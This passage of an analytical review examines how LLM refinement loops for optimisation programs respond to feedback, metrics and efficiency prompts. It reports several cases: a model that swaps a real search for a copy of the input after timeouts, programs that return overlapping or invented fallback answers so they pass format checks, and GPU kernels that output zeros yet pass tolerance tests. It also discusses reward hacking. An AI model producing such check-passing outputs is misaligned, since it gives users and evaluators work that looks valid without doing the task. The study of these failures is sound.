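Sun and colleagues report three further measures. "Valid Solution" is the share of problems on which a program is valid for every test instance, so a single timeout makes the problem count as failed. A trivial program passes this test easily. "Above Classical" is the share of problems on which the program beats a conventional solver chosen by the researchers, and "Survival Rate" is the share of instances on which it scores above 99% of the best known value. A trivial program would usually score zero on both. Some evaluators count every suboptimal solution as wrong, which matters for the experiments on prompts that ask for efficiency.

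The results show how much these measures can differ. Each of the five methods below used OpenAI's o3-mini to write 64 programs per problem and kept the program that scored best on a set of development instances.

| Method | Valid Solution | Average score | Above Classical | Survival Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (independent programs) | 0.472 | 0.774 | 0.417 | 0.285 |
| AIDE (drafts, debugs and improves a tree of programs) | 0.528 | 0.753 | 0.278 | 0.227 |
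| ReEvo (evolves programs with written reflections) | 0.555 | 0.774 | 0.444 | 0.320 |
| Greedy Refinement (keeps revising the best program so far) | 0.555 | 0.840 | 0.694 | 0.448 |
| FunSearch (evolves a pool of programs) | 0.500 | 0.842 | 0.639 | 0.426 |

AIDE was fully valid on more problems than Best-of-N but did worse on the other three measures. Sun and colleagues suggest that its debugging steps may explain the higher validity. ReEvo and Greedy Refinement were fully valid on equally many problems, but Greedy Refinement beat the conventional solver on 25 of the 36 problems, while ReEvo beat it on 16. An evaluator who looked only at validity would have missed these differences, though they do not show that any method produced trivial programs.

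ALE-Bench takes its problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a programming competition that scores optimisation programs on solution quality. Chen and colleagues describe its scoring as "ELO-style", after the chess rating system, which rates players relative to one another. The contest would accept a trivial solution as valid, but the solution would get a low rating if most contestants wrote a real search. The rating depends on the strength of the other contestants, so it does not directly measure the distance to the best possible solution.

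Reducing the results to passes and failures discards much of this information. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* dataset does so for 102 models on 40 problems, recording only whether the judge accepted each program. Two versions of GPT-5.1 have perfect scores of 1, and the next two models have 0.995. With 40 problems and five refinement budgets, 0.995 would mean one rejection in 200 results. Acceptance alone can hardly separate these models, even if the quality of their solutions differs widely.

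## Why the next attempt gives up solution quality

Chen and colleagues calculate the Quality-Yield Index (QYI) from finished programs, but during the refinement loop the model works only from its prompt. The feedback in that prompt plausibly explains why the model replaced a slow search with a copy of the input. This explanation is partly inference, because the case study includes the programs but not the feedback between them.

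### The two feedback prompts

The model starts with a system prompt that requests both "computational efficiency and solution quality", gives the time limit, and states that feedback will include "runtime metrics and correctness evaluation".

After each attempt, the framework sends the input file and an execution message for every test case, followed by one of two sets of guidance. If any test case failed, the guidance has six points:

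1. Check for compilation errors and crashes.
2. Handle all edge cases and satisfy the constraints.
3. Match the input and output formats.
4. Implement the required functions without forbidden libraries.
5. If no test case has a valid solution, find the root cause and fix it.
6. If some test cases have valid solutions, try to improve the solution.

None of the six points mentions running time. Only the last could be a request for a lower cost, and the five before it are about failures.

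If every test case passed, the guidance is to address weaknesses, introduce "more advanced or efficient algorithms" and improve the results, especially where the last program did badly.

The guidance the model receives therefore depends only on validity. A search that solves four of five demonstration circuits with a quality of 0.95 and times out on the fifth has a QYI of 0.87, but the model gets the list about failures. A copying program with a quality of 0.2 on all five circuits has a QYI of 0.33, and the model gets the request for better algorithms.

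This rule may also explain why the model returned to a real search in attempt 3. If the copy passed all the demonstration tests, the next prompt included the request for more advanced algorithms. Chen and colleagues do not make this connection.

The explanation assumes that attempt 1 failed on at least one demonstration circuit. This is not certain, because the demonstration circuits are small and Chen and colleagues report that attempt 1 timed out on larger ones. If attempt 1 had solved all the demonstration circuits, the model would not have seen a timeout before writing the copy. But a copy of the input would be a strange response to a request for better algorithms, so an earlier failure seems more likely.

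### What the model learns from a timeout

A timed-out run of attempt 1 left no solution to score, so the model received a failure with no objective value and no indication of how good the unfinished mapping would have been. A timeout also gives only a lower limit on the running time, so a program that needs 11 seconds and one that needs 11 hours get the same result from a ten-second test.

Models struggle to fix timeouts even when they are told to speed up the code. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) selected 32 problems from the programming website LeetCode that models often failed. They gave four models, including GPT-o4-mini, up to ten attempts per problem in Python and in Java. After a wrong answer, the model received the test case, the expected output and its own output. After a timeout, it received only a message that the code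 had taken too long and an instruction to reduce the algorithm's time complexity.

Zhang and Kothari counted a failure as fixed if the next program passed more test cases. By this measure, the models fixed 407 of 1,184 wrong answers (34%), but only 46 of 230 timeouts (20%). Zhang and Kothari suggest that timeouts are harder because the program needs restructuring. The shorter message may also contribute, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

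In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten Java programs in a row that exceeded the time limit. Nine of them each passed 99.56% of the tests. The model kept revising an algorithm that was too slow, which is the opposite of an overcorrection.

A LeetCode test checks for a correct answer, so a faster program that skips the hard part of the computation fails, whereas the copy in circuit mapping passes.

### Why removing the search is an easy repair

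A model has several ways to fix a mapping program that times out. It can limit the number of cuts per gate, but it must guess a limit low enough. It can add a timer with a fallback solution, but this requires more code and a way to stop the search safely. Copying the input takes little code and will almost certainly finish in time.

Copying is the safest of these repairs if the aim is to remove every reported failure. The loss of quality shows only later, when the feedback includes the number of tables in the copied circuit.

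The prompts, the programs and attempt 1's timeouts on larger circuits are documented, but the claim that a timeout message caused the model to remove the search is an inference. The system prompt required code without explanations or comments, so the published programs contain no reasons for the change. A direct test would start many runs from the same slow program, vary only the feedback, and count how often the next program drops the search.

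*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) describes a system that already gives more specific feedback to a model writing functions that guide a planning program. After a timeout, the system inspects the code for a known cause. If the function goes through all facts or operators every time the planner calls it, the feedback identifies that loop and recommends doing the work once at the start. The prompt also compares the program's results with a baseline's and includes the instruction "Do NOT start from scratch", which is meant to stop the model from discarding working code. In circuit mapping, similar feedback could identify the unlimited lists of cuts and recommend a limit.

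Leaving out error messages altogether does not seem to help. Chen and colleagues tested three evolutionary frameworks, HSEvo, ReEvo and EoH, which generate hundreds of programs but do not use execution errors or verifier results as feedback. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, each had a QYI of about 0.45, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary loop. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to the missing feedback, although these frameworks also lose context between rounds.

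### Do more rounds of feedback lower quality?

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of feedback rounds for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The first three columns of results cover the whole benchmark, and the last covers only pickup and delivery with time windows.

| Feedback rounds | Yield | Quality | QYI | QYI, pickup and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.729 | 0.625 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 0.606 | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.333 |
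| 10 | 0.647 | 0.670 | 0.617 | 0.420 |

From five rounds to ten, overall quality fell by 0.06 while yield rose by 0.04. Chen and colleagues suggest that too much feedback can overwhelm the model and make the most important information harder to find.

The evidence for this is weak. The three yields correspond to 135, 132 and 141 solved instances out of 218, and the QYI values differ by at most 0.009. The 0.06 fall in average quality could come from a single problem, since a drop of 0.43 on circuit mapping alone would produce it.

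Another reason for caution is that the benchmark reports the attempt with the highest QYI for each problem. Quality can fall if a later program solves more instances but finds worse solutions, because its QYI may still be higher. But the QYI itself cannot fall when a run continues from five attempts to ten, since the first five remain available. The drop in QYI from 0.626 to 0.617 therefore cannot come from extending one run, though chance differences could explain it if the rows come from separate runs.

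The meaning of "feedback round" in the table is also unclear. The row for ten rounds matches the main experiment, where Gemini-2.5-Pro's first attempts solved 20.2% of the instances. The row for one round has a yield of 61.9%, so it cannot describe those first attempts. It might include a second attempt, written after one round of feedback, or the model might have had ten attempts in every condition but received feedback from only one, five or ten earlier rounds. In the latter case the QYI could fall, but 0.009 would still be a very small difference to interpret.

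On pickup and delivery, by contrast, the score rose clearly with more feedback. The three QYI values are consistent with solving 4, 6 and 8 of 30 instances at nearly the expert's quality. Other combinations are possible, but this one would mean that feedback raised yield without lowering quality.

The type of failure may explain the difference from the circuit-mapping case. Gemini-2.5-Pro's first pickup-and-delivery program produced usable output for all 30 instances, but the verifier rejected 26 of them, so the failures were broken constraints. Unlike a timeout, the diagnostic messages that the verifier records for broken constraints give the model something specific to repair.

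*Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) provides more counter-evidence, showing that refinement can improve validity and quality together. It compares a single attempt with up to five attempts on two power-allocation problems. More attempts raised the share of solutions that were valid and, among valid solutions, the share that reached the known optimum. With refinement, one model stayed above 90% validity on problems of size 200.

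### How much the feedback covers

The number of demonstration instances also affects the results. On pickup and delivery, Chen and colleagues measured a QYI of 0.235 with no demonstrations, 0.283 with three and 0.420 with five. But across the whole benchmark, three demonstrations gave a lower QYI than none (0.536 compared with 0.600), and five gave 0.617. They explain this by suggesting that a model can overfit to a few unrepresentative examples. Small circuits are unrepresentative because they give little information about how running time grows.

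Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) studied the coverage of feedback more directly in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*. In one experiment, a model repeatedly revised Python programs that played eight Atari games. Before each revision, it saw either a single move and its immediate reward or a longer stretch of play. Over five trials per game, longer feedback worked better in four games, including Pong and Space Invaders, and single-move feedback worked better in the other four.

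They also had a model improve a prompt and the code that extracts answers for difficult reasoning tasks, using one, three or five examples per revision. Larger batches often helped early on, but the gains could level off, and the best batch size differed between tasks. Adding more feedback of the same kind therefore does not reliably help. For a program that times out, measuring where the time went may be more useful than several more timeout messages.

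### The C++ comparison and time pressure

If slow execution leads models to choose simple algorithms, a faster programming language should leave more time for searching. Chen and colleagues tried this on circuit mapping by asking Gemini-2.5-Pro for a C++ program. They allowed only one attempt because connecting C++ to the feedback loop was difficult.

| Program | Attempts | Circuits solved (of 31) | Yield | Quality | QYI |
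|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 10 | 23 | 0.742 | 0.642 | 0.689 |
| C++ | 1 | 24 | 0.774 | 0.349 | 0.481 |

The first Python attempt solved no circuits, more likely because it crashed than because it timed out. Chen and colleagues blame timeouts, but their results show that the program failed on every circuit at the execution stage, and the benchmark counts timeouts at the following stage.

The low quality of the C++ program cannot be an overcorrection, because the model had received no feedback before writing it. So a model can write a fast but weak mapper on its first attempt. There is also no sign that faster execution improved the search, since the C++ program's mappings were much worse.

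However, the comparison changes both the language and the number of attempts. The Python result is the best of ten programs, and the C++ program might have improved with feedback. Ten attempts in each language would be a fairer test, and running the Python loop with different time limits would test the effect of time pressure more directly.

### Small changes and complete rewrites

Models that are good at iterative optimisation tend to make small, reliable improvements. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 models on eight tasks, including two on bin-packing heuristics. In each of 30 generations, a model proposed ten new candidates based on some of the best earlier ones. With two runs for each model and task, this produced 72,000 candidates.

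Larger differences between candidates and their parents were associated with worse final results (standardised coefficient -0.33). This coefficient shrank to -0.02 once the analysis also included how often candidates improved on their parents. Large changes therefore seem to do harm mainly because they are less likely to be improvements.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced some candidates with proposals from a model that was worse at refinement. Results on bin packing and 60-city routes steadily worsened as the share of these proposals grew. This supports the idea that weaker refinement causes worse results, although the replacement model may have differed in other ways. Most of the models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, are now several generations old.

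Attempt 2 on circuit mapping fits the pattern of a large change that made the solutions worse. Zhang and colleagues' loop kept the best candidates as parents, so a poor one could not replace them. But HeuriGym's loop has no such rule, and its guidance refers to the program from the previous round.

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues also found in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) that models prefer to search near their best result. They gave three models 50 trials to minimise unknown functions, showing them only the earlier points and their values. They compared the models with CMA-ES, a conventional algorithm that adjusts where it samples as results come in. The models beat it on an average of 82 out of 100 artificial functions with many local minima, but on only 13 of 48 five-dimensional benchmark functions. In a separate test, the models started from ten random points, and their next proposal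 was always closest to the best point so far, even when another point was more recent.

A complete rewrite seems surprising given this, but timeouts may explain it. Every trial in those tests returned a value, so the model always had a best point to stay near. If a program times out on every demonstration instance, it returns no values. The model then has no measured solution to improve, and a complete rewrite may look as promising as a small change. This explanation is a conjecture, and it is less plausible if attempt 1 solved some of the demonstration circuits.

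Feedback can reduce the number of correct programs. Redko and colleagues had models improve programs for graphics processors over five rounds, in either CUDA, a widely used language, or the much less common TVM IR. On the harder set of tasks with small inputs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of correct programs rose from 35% to 56% in CUDA but fell from 77% to 49% in TVM IR. Redko and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's greater familiarity with CUDA, but acknowledge that the two tasks also differed in other ways.

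### Gains in the first rounds

Much of the benefit of refinement comes early. In HeuriGym, the nine original models had solved an average of 26% of the instances after one attempt, 53% after five and 56% after ten. These percentages are cumulative and measure only whether solutions were valid, so they do not show when quality improved. In the circuit-mapping case, the fifth program was the best.

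Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, found that gains came even earlier when Claude Opus 4.6 tuned classification rules and the settings of machine-learning models. Li ran the basic method three times on each of four tasks. When Claude tuned a small language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the first round raised validation accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points, and the second added only 0.3 to 0.5 points. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that refinement can also bring almost no gain in speed for solvers of constraint problems.

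Li's basic method keeps a new version only if it scores higher than the current one. On two tasks, Li compared this rule with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version to explore. Simulated annealing did no better on either task and needed about twice as many rounds or evaluations. With only three runs per method, small differences could be due to chance.

Such a rule can favour a simpler program. In one of Li's runs, the model cut a set of cancer-classification rules from 11 to 9. Accuracy on the training data fell from 100% to 98.2%, but validation accuracy rose from 95.6% to 97.4%, so the method kept the shorter set. The outcome depends on which score the rule compares. In the circuit-mapping case, a rule based on yield would have replaced the slow search with the copy, while a rule based on QYI could have kept the search.

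## What happens when the prompt asks for efficiency

HeuriGym's system prompt asks for speed and solution quality together, so its results cannot show the effect of a stronger request for speed. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (May 2026) tests this directly. Three models wrote solvers for the same 100 problems, once with a prompt that asked only for correct code and once with a prompt that also asked for an efficient search. With the efficiency prompt, the paper repeatedly found a "heuristic trap", in which the model adds a shortcut meant to save time and the program's answers become less reliable.

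### The benchmark and the two prompts

The 100 problems come from an earlier benchmark in *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026), which had one instance per problem. They include puzzles, timetables and packing tasks. For 58 of them any valid solution will do, and the other 42 have an objective. The extended benchmark, CP-SynC-XL, has 4,577 instances. The researchers removed the instances that their reference solver could not settle within 256 seconds, which left 2,565. The results below use these instances, except for the refinement statistics, which use about 4,500.

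The verifier is stricter than HeuriGym's. It first checks the constraints, then uses the reference solver to look for a valid solution with a better objective value. If one exists, the answer counts as incorrect, however small the difference. A packing that uses four bins when three are enough gets the same score as a packing with an overfilled bin.

GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote solvers in three ways:

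- In plain Python, the model writes the entire search itself, using only the standard library.
- In Python with OR-Tools, the model describes the variables, constraints and objective, and Google's CP-SAT solver does the searching.
- In MiniZinc with OR-Tools, CP-SAT also does the searching, but the model writes the description in MiniZinc, a language made for stating constraints.

For the two Python methods, the plain prompt's only advice on the algorithm is to produce a correct solver. The efficiency prompt recommends heuristics "whenever possible", discourages exhaustive search as the main approach, and suggests random restarts and tight bounds on the objective. Both prompts forbid the program from setting its own time limit, because models often added one, which cut the search short.

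Each program then went through a refinement loop of up to four rounds. It had to run on a small instance, produce output in the right format, and finish a harder instance within 30 seconds. If it failed, the model received the error and its previous code. The checks did not compare the answer with the reference solution, so a program that quickly returned a wrong answer in the right format could pass.

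### Returned answers and correct answers

Each cell below gives two percentages of the 2,565 instances. The first is the share for which the program returned a well-formed answer within 256 seconds, and the second is the share for which that answer was correct.

| Method | Prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | Plain | 47.8 / 29.1 | 78.1 / 63.4 | 70.8 / 60.6 |
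| Plain Python | Efficiency | 56.8 / 29.5 | 78.1 / 63.0 | 76.1 / 64.0 |
| Python with OR-Tools | Plain | 52.3 / 43.9 | 78.6 / 70.2 | 81.6 / 71.6 |
| Python with OR-Tools | Efficiency | 53.8 / 36.5 | 80.2 / 71.1 | 81.4 / 72.2 |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | Plain | 33.8 / 30.0 | 56.5 / 52.2 | 58.8 / 54.4 |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | Efficiency | 32.3 / 26.9 | 59.7 / 54.1 | 57.0 / 50.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.2's plain Python programs most closely resemble the circuit-mapping case. With the efficiency prompt, they returned about 230 more answers, but only about 10 more correct ones. An evaluator who counted only returned answers would have seen a clear improvement. With OR-Tools, the same model's share of correct answers fell by 7.4 percentage points.

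The two stronger models did not show this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plain Python programs returned about 136 more answers with the efficiency prompt and got about 87 more right. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the share of correct answers changed by less than two points with every method. If each problem counts equally, regardless of how many instances it has, the share rose by 1.2, 1.7 and 2.2 points with the three methods. For plain Python, the table shows a small loss but this weighting gives a small gain, so the effect is too small to have a clear direction.

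The efficiency prompt improved speed only slightly. The paper's abstract reports median speed-ups of 1.03 to 1.12, so a ten-second run would take 8.9 to 9.7 seconds. In the detailed results, the median is about 1.0 for both Python methods, so gains of that size probably come from MiniZinc. With the two Python methods, 40% to 63% of the instances solved under both prompts took longer with the efficiency prompt.

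### Five kinds of outcome

The researchers sorted every run into one of five classes:

- **Correct:** the verifier accepts the answer.
- **Suboptimal:** the answer is valid, but a better one exists.
- **UNSAT** (short for "unsatisfiable"): the answer contradicts the constraints of the reference model.
- **Invalid:** the verifier rejects the answer in some other way.
- **No solution:** the program returns nothing usable within 256 seconds.

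A copied circuit would count as suboptimal. This class is small. The paper gives exact counts of wrong answers for the plain prompt, and in plain Python they are as follows:

| Model | Wrong answers | UNSAT | Suboptimal | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 739 | 631 | 87 | 21 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 377 | 311 | 55 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 262 | 226 | 28 | 8 |

Suboptimal answers make up 170 of these 1,378 errors, or 12%. Their share would be higher among the 42 problems with an objective, because the other 58 cannot have a suboptimal answer. Timeouts may still be more common than suboptimal answers among those 42, since "no solution" is the largest class of failure for every model and method, and almost all runs in that class hit the time limit.

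The paper describes suboptimal answers as essentially absent when CP-SAT does the search, but its counts are less clear-cut, with 68 such answers for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 19 for GPT-5.3-Codex using OR-Tools. CP-SAT finds the best solution to the problem as the model describes it, so if the model adds a constraint the real problem doesn't have, that solution can be worse than the true optimum.

Many wrong answers come from mistranslating the problem rather than from giving up a search. The researchers manually checked 750 UNSAT answers from the OR-Tools programs and traced every one to a mistranslation, such as a forgotten constraint or a misread output format. To estimate how many of the plain Python errors came from the search itself, they attributed an error to translation if the model also failed on that problem with OR-Tools, and to the search otherwise. By this rough method, faulty searches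 caused 63% of the plain Python errors for GPT-5.3-Codex, 51% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### First valid answers and invented answers

One way to get a suboptimal answer is to stop at the first valid one, without comparing costs. In outline, such a program does this:

```python
for order in orders_to_try:
    if is_valid(order):
        return order
```

This kind of failure was most common in the cyclic bandwidth problem, where a program arranges the vertices of a graph in a circle so that linked vertices are close together. Every arrangement is valid, so the first one tried will pass any test of validity. The three models gave 83 wrong answers to this problem. Since an arrangement can hardly be wrong except by being suboptimal, the problem probably accounts for about half of the 170 suboptimal answers.

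Invented answers were more common. In the perfect square problem, a program has to fit a set of small squares into a large one without overlaps. GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python program limited the number of steps in its search and did not search the largest instances at all. Simplified, the code for those instances was:

```python
if n > 34 or size > 90:
    return [[0, 0]] * n   # all squares in one corner
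```

The output has the right format, but the squares lie on top of one another. All 60 of the program's recorded answers were wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a similar program for a chessboard problem that requires a closed path of knight's moves. If 20 random starts failed, the program listed the board's squares row by row, under a comment that included the words "hope for the best".

The researchers attribute about 330 wrong answers on five problems to such fallbacks, almost twice the number of suboptimal answers. These programs came from the plain prompt, so the behaviour occurs even without a request for efficiency. The refinement loop may encourage it, because a program that times out on the harder instance fails the check, while one that returns overlapping squares passes. The study did not test this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no wrong answers to the perfect square problem, and the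 researchers note that its programs more often return nothing when the search fails.

The overlapping squares are useless, but a verifier catches them immediately. A fallback on the cyclic bandwidth problem would be harder to notice because it would be valid, like the copied circuit.

### Six patterns under the efficiency prompt

The researchers compared each program with the same model's program for the same problem under the plain prompt to see what the efficiency prompt changed. They describe six patterns. The last three columns show the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the problems where a model's code matched the pattern.

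| Pattern | Method | Share of programs | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Unproved bounds | Python with OR-Tools | 13.5% | +2.8 | +2.2 | −6.7 |
| B. Equivalent constraints that slow the solver | Python with OR-Tools | 4.0% | +15.0 | −7.8 | +2.9 |
| C. A starting solution computed by hand-written code | Python with OR-Tools | 19.5% | +0.9 | +1.8 | +6.1 |
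| D. Incomplete search | Plain Python | 16.2% | +1.8 | +5.5 | −3.7 |
| E. Optimisation turned into satisfaction | MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 0.7% | −33.4 | No cases | No cases |
| F. Many redundant constraints | MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 29.1% | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.2 |

Twelve of the 16 averages are positive, which is surprising for a list of failure modes. Some are based on very few problems (GPT-5.3-Codex had only two cases each of patterns B and E). The changes also vary widely between problems. With pattern F, accuracy fell by at least five points on 22.5% of the problems and rose by at least five on 25%.

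Pattern D is the closest to the removal of the search in circuit mapping. A complete search continues until it has ruled out every better solution. An incomplete one often has a cap on its number of steps:

```python
best = first_solution()
for step in range(max_steps):
    candidate = small_change(best)
    if cost(candidate) < cost(best):
        best = candidate
return best
```

The program returns `best` after the last step even if a better solution exists, and the output doesn't show that a cap ended the search. Under the efficiency prompt, 12 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 99 plain Python programs had such a cap. On five of those 12 problems, accuracy was at least five points lower than with the plain prompt.

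In plain Python, GPT-5.3-Codex lost the most accuracy on the anti-magic square, a grid of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals must have different, consecutive sums. With the plain prompt, its program tried every arrangement of a small grid and used random swaps on larger ones. With the efficiency prompt, it dropped the exhaustive search and aimed 85% of its swaps at lines with unsuitable sums. Accuracy fell from 0.826 to 0.087, probably because the search kept returning to the same region. But the efficiency prompt had discouraged exhaustive search and recommended random restarts, so in pattern D the models were partly following the prompt.

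### Bounds and objectives that the model changed

A bound tells the solver to ignore part of the search space. If the bound is correct, the solver saves time and loses nothing, but a wrong bound can exclude the best solution. The paper's example of pattern A is a printing problem. Each template has a fixed number of slots for designs, every design has a demand, and the objective is to use as few pressings as possible. GPT-5.3-Codex limited how many copies of a design one template could produce. In simplified form:

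```python
surplus = slots * pressings - total_demand
limit = demand[i] + surplus
```

With this program, accuracy on the problem fell from 1.00 to 0.43. The researchers attribute the drop to the limit, which the model never proved. They argue that the limit fails when one design has to absorb most of the surplus.

However, the limit allows one design to take the whole surplus. Suppose 30 pressings with four slots print 120 copies and the total demand is 110. No design can then exceed its demand by more than the surplus of 10 copies without leaving another design short, so the limit is correct as long as every design must meet its demand. Something else probably caused the drop. The program also replaced a single minimisation with a series of yes-or-no tests for different numbers of pressings, and those tests included multiplications that CP-SAT may handle slowly. Only a run without the limit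 could show whether the limit caused the drop.

This example shows that the pattern labels reveal little about causes. The researchers found the patterns with a script that assigns pattern A to any program with a comment containing "upper bound", without checking whether the bound is true. They do report, though, that GPT-5.3-Codex's bounds were typically correct and DeepSeek-V3.2's often were not, which fits the opposite signs in the table. They also call the labels proxies, not proof that a pattern caused an error.

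In pattern E, the program stops optimising altogether. One problem asks for the smallest number of shifts that covers a bus timetable, and the input includes a lower bound on that number. GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc program for the plain prompt ended with an instruction to minimise the number of shifts. Its last version for the efficiency prompt contained these lines instead:

```
constraint total_shifts = min_num_shifts;
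solve satisfy;
```

The program now looks for any solution that uses exactly the lower bound, which works only if the bound can be reached. In bin packing, six items of size 6 add up to 36 units, so bins of 10 units give a lower bound of four bins. But no two of these items fit in one bin, so the minimum is six, and a program that searches only for four-bin solutions finds none. On the bus problem, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.083.

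The researchers found the change in the program's final refinement, and the loop requests a refinement only after a failed check. Like the copied circuit, the change was therefore a response to a failure, and it removed the work of improving the objective. Unlike the copying program, this one should usually return no solution, which a yield measure would detect.

Hand-written shortcuts can also help. For the closed knight's tour, where a knight visits every square once and returns to its start, GPT-5.3-Codex added a classic rule for choosing the next move (pattern C) and passed the resulting tour to CP-SAT. Accuracy rose from 0.067 to 0.567. This shortcut was safe because any complete tour is a correct answer.

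### Refinement repaired crashes more than speed

The researchers compared each program's first version that ran on the small instance with its last version after refinement. The table covers the two Python methods and about 4,500 instances.

| Method | Prompt | Accuracy, first working version | Accuracy, final version | Change (points) | Median speed-up | Instances that became slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
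| Plain Python | Plain | 40.3% | 41.8% | +1.5 | 1.03 | 37.8% |
| Plain Python | Efficiency | 43.1% | 42.9% | −0.2 | 1.01 | 45.2% |
| Python with OR-Tools | Plain | 43.5% | 47.1% | +3.5 | 1.01 | 42.9% |
| Python with OR-Tools | Efficiency | 45.4% | 46.8% | +1.4 | 0.99 | 51.9% |

The gains came almost entirely from instances where the first version had crashed or produced output in the wrong format. Programs that already worked did not become noticeably faster, although the 30-second check was meant to encourage speed.

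The paper calls refinement under the efficiency prompt "partially counterproductive", because models tended to keep the shortcuts they had already added. Its evidence for plain Python is that only the first version solved 99 instances and only the final version solved 89. A difference of ten out of about 4,500 could easily be chance. The efficiency prompt also led to higher final accuracy in plain Python, 42.9% compared with 41.8%.

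Refinement looks much more useful if the comparison includes programs that initially failed to run. Song and Cohen had models write MiniZinc programs for the original 100 instances, with and without up to four rounds of repair. Repair raised accuracy from 47.7% to 69.0% for Qwen3-Next and from 22.0% to 41.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

Adding a correctness test to the loop is hard without a reference solution. Song and Cohen had models write their own checkers from the problem description, and these rejected between 15% and 26% of correct reference solutions, depending on the model. When the loop used the checkers to guide repairs and choose the final program, accuracy did not improve (for Qwen3-Next, 77.7% compared with 78.0%). It rose to 82.3% only when additional model calls reviewed the programs and the checkers' results before choosing a program.

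### How far the results apply to poor but valid solutions

The study's scoring limits what it can add to the circuit-mapping case. It does not record how far a suboptimal answer is from the optimum, so a solution 1% worse than the optimum and a copy of the input would score the same. The instances also favour exact solvers, because the reference solver had to settle each one within 256 seconds, and heuristics are most useful on instances too large for that. The results are therefore better evidence of how often programs find the optimum than of how much quality they give up.

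Other evidence suggests that a brief request for efficiency has little effect. Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, gave three models 50 programming contest problems and varied one sentence of the prompt. Compared with a neutral prompt, a request for efficient code raised the average share of speed tests passed from 71.0% to 72.4% and left correctness almost unchanged (87.2% compared with 87.4%). For o4-mini-high, the model that wrote the copying program, neither score changed by more than 0.2 points. The detailed advice in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* may have had larger effects because it named specific techniques. The tasks also differ, because contest problems, like those from LeetCode, usually have a definite right answer.

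Published speed gains are often hard to interpret. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of methods for making model-written code faster, more secure or easier to maintain. Of the results that reported an improvement in the intended property, almost three in ten did not report correctness, and about a quarter reported that correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower. In the paper's own tests, about half of the efficiency methods cut running time without reducing the number of instructions executed, so they may not have produced better algorithms.

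*Formalize, Don't Optimize* recommends that models describe the problem and leave the search to an established solver, and that users test any shortcut before relying on it. Tested shortcuts were very effective in an earlier experiment. In *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models*, Voboril, Ramaswamy and Szeider (2024) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for additional constraints that narrow a solver's search. Such constraints can be wrong and exclude every solution, so the system tried each one on about 15 easy instances, kept those that worked best together, and was designed to run the narrowed versions alongside the original program. Some constraints reduced solving time by up to 99%. Voboril and colleagues tested only problems where any valid solution is enough, because with an objective they would also have had to measure solution quality.

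## When the objective score rises without better solutions

In the circuit-mapping case, comparing the table counts was enough to show that the copying program was worse. Optimisation programs can also fail in the opposite way, when the score improves but the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Comparing scores does not reveal this failure, because the score itself is misleading.

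The score can rise without better solutions because many objectives are proxies, quantities that are easy to measure and stand in for what the evaluator cares about. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) describes Goodhart's law as the principle that a proxy can lose its value as a measure once it becomes the target of optimisation. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that raises the measured score without a matching gain in the intended objective.

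Both definitions compare a score with a goal, so neither requires intent from the model. Overcorrection doesn't require intent either. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two programs that passed a correctness test without doing the required computation. The test allowed a fixed error, 0.01 for one number format, so a program that outputs only zeros passes if every correct value is smaller than the allowed error. The model wrote both programs in ordinary sampling, with no optimisation pressure towards a higher score.

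### Costs that replace slower measurements

A proxy can mislead even if no program exploits it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *HeuriGym* that their cost functions are proxies, chosen because a computer can evaluate them quickly. Confirming the quality of a chip design requires back-end synthesis, the slow later steps that turn the design into a physical layout. In the sciences, the final check is a physical experiment. A protein sequence with an excellent computed score can still fail to fold into the target shape in a laboratory.

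In circuit mapping, HeuriGym counts lookup tables as a proxy for what a chip designer cares about, which is the area of the finished circuit. A mapping with more tables can take up less area, because on many FPGAs one physical six-input table can hold two smaller functions if together they have at most five different inputs. Suppose mapping A has 100 tables that all use six inputs, and mapping B has 110 tables, of which 40 can share in pairs. Mapping A fills 100 physical tables, while B fills 70 + 20 = 90. If A is the reference, B gets a quality of 100/110, or 0.91, although it takes up less of the chip. The wiring also needs space, and its length is unknown until the design software has placed the tables and routed the wires.

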